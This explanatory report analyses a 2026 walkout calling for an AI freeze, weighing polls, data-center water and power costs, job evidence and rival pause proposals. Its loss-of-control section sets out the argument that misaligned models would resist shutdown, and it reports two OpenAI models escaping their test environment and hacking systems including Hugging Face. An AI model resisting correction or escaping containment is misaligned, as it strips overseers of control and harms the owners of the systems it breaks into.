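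Polls also show majority support for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), respondents preferred strict regulation to minimal regulation by more than two to one. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported last December that voters overwhelmingly preferred careful development to rapid development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause, asked the question closest to the walkout's demand.

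| Poll | Date | Sample | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults; margin of error 2.9 points | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Rutgers University | August 2026 | Americans | Strict regulation because of potential risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59%, 25% |
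| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb. 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% "too little" |
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23, 2026 | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Fox News, in Balara | December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |
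| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025 | Adults | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favor |

These results are better evidence of public support for a slowdown than for a freeze. People can easily agree with "careful", and they can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published a month before the walkout, concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's result suggests support for stopping, but the institute asked about a pause that would last until someone proved AI safe. The walkout's freeze would end once the public and Congress had set rules, and people might answer a question about that differently.

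More than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, according to a survey that Mousicos (2026) covered four days before the midterms in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. This opposition is closer to Irreplaceable's long-term aim than to the freeze, because a voter could want to ban superintelligence and still be happy with somewhat better chatbots.

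A good reply to the sign is that Americans did elect a government, and it has so far chosen light regulation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that President Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. If voters wanted a freeze, they could vote for candidates who promised one.

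A vote for president covers dozens of issues at once, which weakens this reply. Only 31% of adults approve of how Trump is dealing with AI, and 39% say they trust neither party to do a good job with it. But the polls have a similar weakness, because people lose nothing by telling an interviewer that AI is moving too fast, and none of the questions in the table includes what they might have to give up. Even a majority may never affect an election if its members care only a little about AI.

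It is also unclear whether people want politicians to make these decisions. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI, the top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, none of which are elected. AI companies, also unelected, came fourth, so the public may care less about elections than about keeping the decision away from people who profit from it. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

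### "Water For People, Not Data Centers"

The second San Francisco sign reflects a worry that data centers take water people need. A student at the August protest at OpenAI's Washington office shared that worry, saying her generation had no guarantee of clean drinking water or of jobs after college (Common Dreams, 2026).

Published figures for data centers' water use can differ greatly and still be correct, because they measure different things. Some are for water withdrawn, which is everything a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or a city's pipes. Others are for water consumed, the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, so they consume much of what they withdraw. Cooling with air or a sealed loop of liquid avoids this but often takes more electricity.

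Generating electricity also consumes water, because coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it for cooling. Wind turbines and solar panels use almost none. The federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion gallons, roughly twelve times as much. The second figure is much less certain, partly because such estimates depend on how researchers count evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

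Both figures cover all data centers, including those that store email and stream video, so AI's share was smaller. They are also three years old, and companies have built many more data centers since.

Google publishes water figures for individual sites, including the one at Council Bluffs, Iowa, which consumed roughly 1 billion gallons in 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency says an average American family uses a little over 300 gallons a day at home, or about 110,000 gallons a year. At that rate, 1 billion gallons would supply about 9,000 households for a year.

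Even that comparison slightly favors Google, because the billion gallons at Council Bluffs are only the water that didn't return, while much of a family's water goes down the drain to a treatment plant and then back to a river. The site removes considerably more water from the area than 9,000 households do.

The usual reply, that data centers are a tiny part of national water use, is true. The US Geological Survey estimated total withdrawals at 322 billion gallons a day in 2015. Data centers consumed about 0.6 billion gallons a day in 2023, including the water for their electricity, or 0.2% of that total. This compares consumption with withdrawals, so it understates data centers' share of the water that people use up. If the sign means that data centers are draining the country of water, it is wrong.

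But water supplies are mostly local, because water is heavy and expensive to move. Spare water in Iowa doesn't help a town in Arizona. Council Bluffs is on the Missouri River, and the same billion gallons would matter a lot more in a desert. Timing matters too, because evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when everyone else also needs more, and a utility has to build enough pipes and pumps for the day of highest demand.

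The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, is better evidence for the protesters. Google's data centers there used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after a legal fight, which the city started to keep the records from a newspaper. Residents can't judge a data center without knowing how much water it uses, so this part of the complaint repeats the one on the first sign.

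The water message may also be less persuasive outside San Francisco. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but Democrats were more likely to care about minimizing environmental harm. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centers had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterms, so local opposition may not follow the national partisan split.

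### Jobs

Irreplaceable says on its walkout page that AI companies are "already stealing our work, destroying jobs". In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer job opportunities, and in a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. These are forecasts, mostly by people with no special knowledge of the labor market, and they don't show that AI has already destroyed jobs.

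The best evidence for the claim concerns young workers. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment from before ChatGPT's release. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall.

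The comparison doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Technology companies overhired during the pandemic and interest rates then rose, and both could have hurt young programmers in particular. The economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and the pattern held when they excluded technology companies. That makes the alternative explanations less likely, but the study still shows only that the pattern coincided with AI's spread.

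Two other studies found much less. The Budget Lab at Yale examined the occupational mix of the whole American workforce in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours.

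These results are compatible. Workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the labor force, so a real decline in their employment could be too small to see in national totals. Companies may also find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to fire existing staff. If so, "destroying jobs" overstates what economists had measured by late 2025, but a student choosing a career had reason to worry.

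All three studies used data from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have improved a lot since then, so the studies can't rule out larger losses in 2026. They also can't show whether new kinds of work will replace the old ones, which is what most of the long-run disagreement is about.

### Electricity bills

The claim that AI is "driving up electricity bills across the country" is partly right. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for Washington, DC, and 13 states, mostly in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available when demand is high, and utilities pass the cost to customers. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year that began in June 2025. That is around $140 for each of the region's roughly 65 million people, although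 businesses pay a good part of it.

The evidence for "across the country" is weaker. In a 2025 study of prices from 2019 to 2024, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers share them. Storms, wildfires and replacing old equipment explained much of the rise in other places.

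Spare capacity probably explains the difference. When a grid has some, a data center helps pay for wires and plants that already exist, but once it runs out, buyers bid for scarce power and the price jumps. Data centers are growing quickly, so the years up to 2024 may be a poor guide to the next few. Who pays also depends on regulators, who can require a data center to cover the cost of the equipment it needs.

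### Loss of control and extinction

Extinction is the most prominent theme on Irreplaceable's walkout page. The argument goes roughly like this. Developers train a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, but they can't fully specify or inspect the goals that result. A model with a slightly wrong goal would usually have a reason to avoid being shut down or corrected, because either would stop it from achieving that goal. People can handle this while they are better than the model at planning and computer security, but they might not be able to once it is much better than they are, and a mistake could then be permanent.

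This argument could fail if future models don't pursue goals persistently enough to resist correction, if training methods improve as fast as the models do, or if failures start small and give developers time to learn. The most relevant evidence is that two OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July. Over four days, they took about 17,600 steps to hack systems on the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*.

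The escape shows that a developer can lose control of a model for days, although people did regain control. It isn't evidence that the models wanted to be free. Someone who expects small failures before large ones would see this as a small one. Someone more worried would answer that four days is a long time, and that a more capable model could have done much more in that time.

### The quotations on the walkout page

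Irreplaceable's main evidence for the danger is a list of seven quotations from early September, under the heading "In their own words". Five are from people who work or worked at AI companies, and two are from senators. The page links to the sources, which are an essay by Amodei, a press release by Senator Bernie Sanders, and posts on X.

Two of the five said directly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Leo Gao, a safety researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years, wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down".

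The chief executives are more restrained. Anthropic's Amodei calls for companies to improve AI models more slowly. OpenAI's Altman says there are two ways that AI could go very badly, and the first is that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The quotation doesn't include the second. In the fifth quotation, Jacob Coxon makes an accusation about a race to superintelligence.

The senators come closest to the walkout's demand. Sanders says it is "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward" with more advanced products, and a bill announced in the press release would temporarily pause advanced AI development. Chris Murphy of Connecticut describes a race to build "a death machine" and says the problem "can easily be solved". That seems optimistic, because the president opposes even a slowdown.

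The quotations are good evidence that some well-informed people take the risk of extinction seriously. A common reply is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. That might explain a chief executive's remarks, but it doesn't fit Coxon or Gao well. Coxon quit and accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives.

They are much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. Irreplaceable chose people who agree with its case, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment that nobody can check against past cases. In a broader survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. That is lower than Hubinger's figure, and many respondents gave even lower ones, but 5% would be an extraordinary risk to accept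 from any other industry.

The campaign also claims more than its own evidence supports. Irreplaceable writes on its home page that the executives "openly admit they're building a doomsday machine" and don't care as long as the money keeps coming. The quotations from Altman and Amodei contain a warning and a call to slow down. Neither man has admitted to not caring, though a reader may well doubt that either will act on his words. In the page's quotations, none of the five people from AI companies asks for a freeze.

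### Would a freeze answer all of this?

Some people want to stop AI for several reasons at once. In *A human environmentalism*, the climate writer Bill McKibben (2026) lists data centers' pollution and power use, lost jobs and the chance of extinction, and calls them "pretty good reasons to pull the plug". He also argues that AI takes away much of the meaning of being human, because people have always defined themselves by their limits and their struggles against them. His example is chatbots that produce imitation *New Yorker* cartoons with a real cartoonist's signature.

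McKibben's example shows a problem with the freeze as a common remedy. Chatbots can already make those cartoons, and a freeze on new models wouldn't stop them. Companies could also still hand existing models a lot of work that they haven't yet. Employers take years to reorganize around a new technology, so jobs could keep disappearing long after training stops. A freeze would probably limit the eventual losses, since less capable models can replace fewer people, but it wouldn't protect the student looking for a first job next spring.

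A freeze would help with the problems data centers cause, though it is hard to say how much. Companies build data centers partly to train future models, and investors might put less money into new data centers if nobody could train a better model. But data centers also run existing models, and that demand could keep growing during a freeze. Limiting how much water a data center can take would help a town with a shortage more than a freeze would, and regulators can protect household electricity bills by changing who pays for new power lines.

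The freeze fits the fear of losing control much better, because that danger grows as models become more capable. It also fits "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" fairly well, since it would give Congress time to decide before the companies had changed the situation. But if Congress looked at the evidence and chose to let development continue, a protester who cares mainly about democracy should accept the result, while someone who believes Hubinger's number probably wouldn't.

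## What a freeze on AI would involve

### What the petition leaves open

The demand in Irreplaceable's petition, "Freeze AI Now", is the same as the walkout's. The freeze would last until rules are set, but Irreplaceable does not appear to have published a definition of what would stop, who would have to stop, or which rules would be enough to end the freeze.

A freeze would most obviously cover the training of larger models. If it covered only that, companies could still make existing models more capable by training them further on particular tasks, giving them better tools, or letting them work longer on each problem. A freeze that also covered these methods would come close to a ban on software updates. Companies may also have finished models that they haven't released, and it is unclear whether the freeze would keep those off the market.

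It is hard to define when the freeze should end. If any law would do, Congress could end the freeze in a month by passing a weak one. If the law had to satisfy the protesters, someone would have to decide which ones, since those worried about AI's water use and those worried about extinction would want different laws. If Congress never agreed on a law, the freeze would become permanent without a vote to make it so.

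Petitions are often so vague that people who would disagree about the details can sign them. An open letter in March 2023 was more exact. It asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for this pause and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The companies didn't pause, and no government required them to.

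### A pause by act of Congress

The closest thing to the walkout's demand in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on September 3 and introduced on September 23. It combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe how it would work:

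1. Work on advanced AI stops as soon as the law takes effect. "Advanced" means a system trained with 10^25 or more operations.
2. The government sets up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of experts to advise it.
3. The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
4. From then on, a company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It has to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

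Superintelligence would stay illegal throughout. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The pause has a clearer end condition than the walkout's freeze, but nobody can say when it would be met. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open and about two and a half years to issue its main mortgage rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the new department empty, while one who disliked regulation would still have to build the regulator to end it.

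That is probably the cleverest part of the design. Under this bill, every month of delay would cost the AI companies money, so they would have a reason to lobby for a working department. Industries usually gain when a regulator is slow to start work, since they can carry on as before.

The ban became somewhat narrower in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. An AI system about as good as a competent office worker might be illegal under that definition. According to Stan, the introduced text requires the system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

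Some AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

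### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race's version of a freeze needs no law. In the wording Sloan gives, the chief executive of each major AI company would promise to pause "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". Once they had all promised, the companies would need a way to check on each other before any of them stopped training.

A conditional promise to pause is appealing because it is safe to make. Suppose a chief executive would most like everyone to stop but would rather race than be the only one who stopped. She loses nothing by promising, because the promise binds her only if the others stop too, which is the outcome she wants. Some executives have talked as if they think this way. A month after Hassabis said he was open to a conditional pause, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

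The weakness of such a freeze is that every company must agree to it. If eight companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance of all eight agreeing would be about 17% (0.8 to the eighth power). The true figure could be higher, because the decisions wouldn't be independent and each promise would make the next one easier. But if one company firmly refuses, the others are released from their promises, and the company that refuses gains the most if the others stop anyway.

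"Credibly" is also an important condition. The Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, wrote in a post that Sloan quotes that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said this would require systems for checking that others around the world had stopped, and that it would help build them. So even a company friendly to the idea sees the conditional pause as something for later. American companies might also need Congress to act, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law.

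The demand has no end date. A company could presumably resume when it liked, which would release the rest.

### An international agreement

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary published in November 2025. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and the halt would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe.

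The draft starts with controls on chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, which very few companies can make, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Countries would also have to find those already sold. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to register it and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

No one could use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be legal under supervision. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of an existing model, which would close one of the gaps in the walkout's slogan. People could keep using today's models.

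An H100 performs about 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so a hidden cluster just below the registration limit, with about 16 of these chips, would need around five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations. Ten such clusters linked together could reach it in six months, which is why the draft also relies on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

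All this is a lot to ask of two governments that don't trust each other. MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### Amodei's plan for testing and waiting

Amodei opposes a general pause and wants something much narrower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law for frontier companies that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a training run that looked too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

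Compared with a freeze, the waiting period would do little at an ordinary pace of development, but it would slow progress much more if companies were moving very fast. If a company takes six months to develop a much stronger model, a wait of two to three months would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. If AI tools cut the work to two months, the cycle would take four or five months with the wait, and progress would slow by half or more. Even if the work took no time at all, the company could take only four to six such steps a year. These limits would hold only if the law defined "much stronger" well enough that companies couldn't avoid the wait by taking many small steps.

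The plan would still let companies build more capable AI indefinitely, unless the government objected to a particular run. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead require companies to get permission first.

| Proposal | What stops | Who has to stop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkout's freeze | Development of more capable AI | Developers in the United States | Rules from the public and Congress |
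| Sanders-Casar bill | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more; superintelligence permanently | Anyone under US law | A staffed department with clear rules, for the pause only |
| Conditional pause | Frontier model development | Every major AI company, once all have agreed | Not stated |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 operations, and research toward superintelligence | Countries that join, led by the US and China | Evidence that development can go ahead safely |
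| Amodei's plan | Runs the government blocks; use of a much stronger model to build the next, for 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies in the United States | Each wait ends by itself |

### Why a compute limit alone does not freeze ability

People who draft laws favor training compute because it is a number that a company can estimate before a training run begins. A limit of 10^26 operations is a natural choice to test, since California's law on frontier models already uses that figure. About 30,000 H100 chips would take three months to perform that many operations.

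A fixed limit on computing would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. They do this by improving the model's design, the data and the training method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If that continues, after *t* years a company could stay within a limit of *L* operations and train a model that would have needed *L* × 6^*t* operations at the start.

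| Years after the limit takes effect | What 10^26 operations are worth, in operations at the start | Limit needed to hold ability level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 x 10^26 | 1.7 x 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 x 10^27 | 2.8 x 10^24 |

After two years, a company could obey the law and still have the equivalent of a training run 36 times the limit. To keep AI ability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level every year. A lower starting limit would only delay the increase. Companies would reach the equivalent of 10^26 in about 15 months under a fixed limit of 10^25, and in a little over two and a half years under MIRI's 10^24.

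The starting level may not stop much either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A limit of 10^26 at the start of the year would still have let Anthropic release those models, some of which advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, which is a problem for any regulator that plans to enforce a limit using such estimates.

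The sixfold figure probably overstates what would happen under a strict limit. Researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, and some improvements may show up only in large models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a reason to limit the total computing power a company can use for research as well as the size of its largest training run. But companies now use AI to do some of the research, so a freeze that left today's models running could let much of the research continue.

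MIRI's draft deals with this by having countries ban research that makes training more efficient or otherwise brings superintelligence closer. They would also ban work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many small, scattered clusters. The table shows why a compute limit needs something like this, but it would be the most intrusive part of any proposal here. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a research ban, governments would have to track what a few thousand researchers were working on and make it a crime to publish some kinds of mathematics. The United States has done this for nuclear weapons design since 1946, though few people outside government had a use for that knowledge.

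The Sanders-Casar bill would ban certain AI abilities, however a company achieves them. This would work better than a compute limit if the abilities were well defined, but the bill's critics say they are not.

### The nuclear freeze as a model

The nuclear freeze movement, which Irreplaceable and Lovely both offer as a model, began with a document much more precise than the walkout's slogan. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed a halt by both sides, covering nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Earlier campaigns had often opposed a single weapon or asked one side to disarm, and Forsberg thought the public avoided such campaigns. She predicted that her own proposal "would attract overwhelming popular support".

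In 1980, activists put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan also carried. In later votes covering about a third of the American electorate, the freeze passed almost everywhere. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York.

Winning over the government was harder. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a nonbinding one in May 1983. The Senate voted it down that autumn. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe a few weeks later, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000.

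In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze. Historians disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves. It made arms control popular, and Reagan's tone softened after 1983. But Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had his own reasons for wanting a deal, and supporters of the American missiles in Europe say the missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain.

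Irreplaceable says that a million people filled Central Park "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This leaves out the five years in between, including the autumn of 1983, one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. The page also says "They walked out in 1982", though the rally was on Saturday, June 12.

The comparison holds up fairly well as a lesson in organizing. The demand was simple, experts called it naive, and it changed what politicians thought voters would accept. The ballot votes, which Irreplaceable's plan doesn't include, are the part most worth copying. They cost little, started in three districts, and measured support among people who would never go to a march.

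The nuclear freeze is weaker as a model for the policy. Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons, whereas a growing number of private companies can train advanced AI. A nuclear freeze would have left each side with roughly the weapons it had, but better methods could keep making AI more capable even under a freeze on training runs. Satellites could count missile silos and seismometers could detect most underground tests, but satellites can't show what a data center is computing. People also use AI every day, and many want it to get better, while the public loses nothing when a missile goes unused.

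Timing may be the most serious difference. Seven years passed between Forsberg's call and the 1987 treaty. If the researchers that Irreplaceable quotes are right about the danger, a campaign that needs seven years to get something better than a freeze might be too slow.

### Competition with China

President Trump gave the usual objection at the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If American companies alone stopped, that lead would shrink.

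The lead over China may not be large. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. A freeze lasting until 2029, when Irreplaceable hopes to have a law, would be many times longer than that. Chinese progress would probably slow too, since following a leader is easier than going first, but it might not stop.

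Supporters reasonably reply that nobody wins a race to build a superintelligent system its makers can't control, whether those makers are in San Francisco or Beijing. But this argument will persuade only people who already think loss of control is likely. Someone who thinks the risk is 1%, and is more afraid of a world run by the Chinese government, will want to keep racing.

The other reply is that countries should stop together. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors also want to use export controls to hold other countries back. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI with Xi Jinping, who was in Washington on a state visit that week. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause before such an agreement exists. He answered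 that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

That is a good argument against leaving the matter to the companies, but it doesn't address the case for getting the agreement first. China has less to gain by signing one once American companies have stopped. A better answer might be a law that delays the pause until China accepts the same terms, which would make the conditional pause national policy.

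In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and that the country needs an AI agency. But he objected to a permanent, unilateral ban. He published this on September 3, before the bill's full text was available, but the full text also includes the permanent ban.

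### Checking that everyone has stopped

Any pause that depends on rivals pausing too needs a way to detect violations. Large violations are not hard to find, because a data center big enough for a frontier training run uses as much electricity as a city and shows up clearly in satellite photographs, and very few factories can make the chips.

A data center looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. Inspectors would need access to records or to the chips themselves, and companies and governments would worry about spying. Cheating also gets easier as training becomes more efficient, because a smaller hidden cluster is enough, so inspections that work in the first year may fail in the fifth.

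An American freeze under an act of Congress avoids most of this, because courts can order companies to hand over records and employees can report violations to the authorities. Verification is an objection mainly to the conditional pause and the MIRI draft, which need it across borders but also best answer the objection about China.

### What people would lose

A freeze would delay any good the next models might do. Casar told reporters he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs" and that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems.

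Sloan replies that people have barely begun to use what already exists. He credits the point to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and thinks today's models could keep businesses and researchers busy for decades. This is probably true of most office work, but it is less comforting for someone with a disease that current models can't help cure.

The disagreement over a freeze depends on how many deaths the delay would cause and how much it would lower the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a freeze that delayed it by one year would lead to roughly six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the freeze would still save more lives than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a very small reduction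 compared with the 5% or 10% chance of extinction that some AI researchers estimate.

So the argument depends mainly on whether a year's freeze would lower the risk at all, and much less on the size of the benefits. It would lower the risk if researchers used the year to learn how to control more capable models, or if Congress used it to write good rules. If neither happened, the freeze would only delay the danger by a year, and the six million deaths would have brought no reduction in risk. The risk could even rise if less careful developers took the lead in the meantime.

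### Definitions that cover too much

The Sanders-Casar bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying AI with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping someone design a biological weapon, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

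Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, makes a strong case that this goes too far. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. The trait of deceiving humans is even looser, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

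A supporter could reasonably answer that the law should stop AI that can automate AI research. But that doesn't justify the word "possess", and it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. The walkout's freeze would have left existing models alone, so the bill is much stricter than the protest on this point.

Congress could probably fix this problem by exempting systems already in use, or by telling the new department to define each trait by a test with a passing score. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans. That bill would also need a better definition. Reason points out that the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

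### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies sometimes welcome rules because they can afford the lawyers and testers needed to comply, while new competitors can't.

The suspicion is fair whenever a chief executive proposes a law for his own industry. One test is whom the rules would hurt most. Amodei's would apply to frontier companies, so a small startup would be exempt until it had a frontier model. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because the others could use the time to catch up, and Anthropic is often near the front. That doesn't look much like a scheme to keep rivals out. The testing rules are easier to suspect, since established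 companies already have evaluators and would probably help write the standards.

This objection could apply to a freeze too, even though a freeze would stop Anthropic and OpenAI along with everyone else. Both companies could go on selling their existing models, and no American competitor could legally train a better one. They could also spend less on training, one of their largest costs. When the Sanders-Casar pause ended, they would be first in line for charters, with more money and lawyers than any newcomer. The rules on charters therefore matter to anyone who went to the rally because nobody elected Big Tech.

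## How OpenAI has responded

It is unknown whether OpenAI responded to the October 20 rally. No statement about it or refusal to comment from the company is known. Companies usually discuss a protest only when a reporter asks, and it is unclear whether any reporter asked OpenAI.

OpenAI's leaders have said much more about the idea of slowing down AI. They made several of their main statements in September, before the walkout, so those can't have been a reply to it.

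### Press inquiries about other protests

OpenAI has mostly kept quiet about protests at its offices. It did not respond when Platformer asked for comment on QuitGPT's rally in March. In August, GeekWire contacted the company about a protest in which activists dressed as rogue AI agents danced in the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington. GeekWire had received no reply when it published its article. OpenAI is not known to have commented on the July march.

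OpenAI has sometimes acted on protesters' complaints. In the week of QuitGPT's rally, it joined Google, Microsoft and others in a White House pledge to pay for the new power generation that their data centers need. The pledge addresses the complaint about electricity bills in principle, but Platformer notes that it has no penalties and relies on states and local utilities to enforce it.

The rally does not deserve credit for this pledge or for the changes to the Pentagon contract. OpenAI first amended the contract the day before the rally, when people were already deleting ChatGPT in large numbers. Losing customers probably worried the company more than the three dozen people at the rally did.

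### The 2025 lockdown and the 2026 attack

OpenAI has also dealt with threats of violence. Nothing connects the two incidents described here to the people who rallied on October 20.

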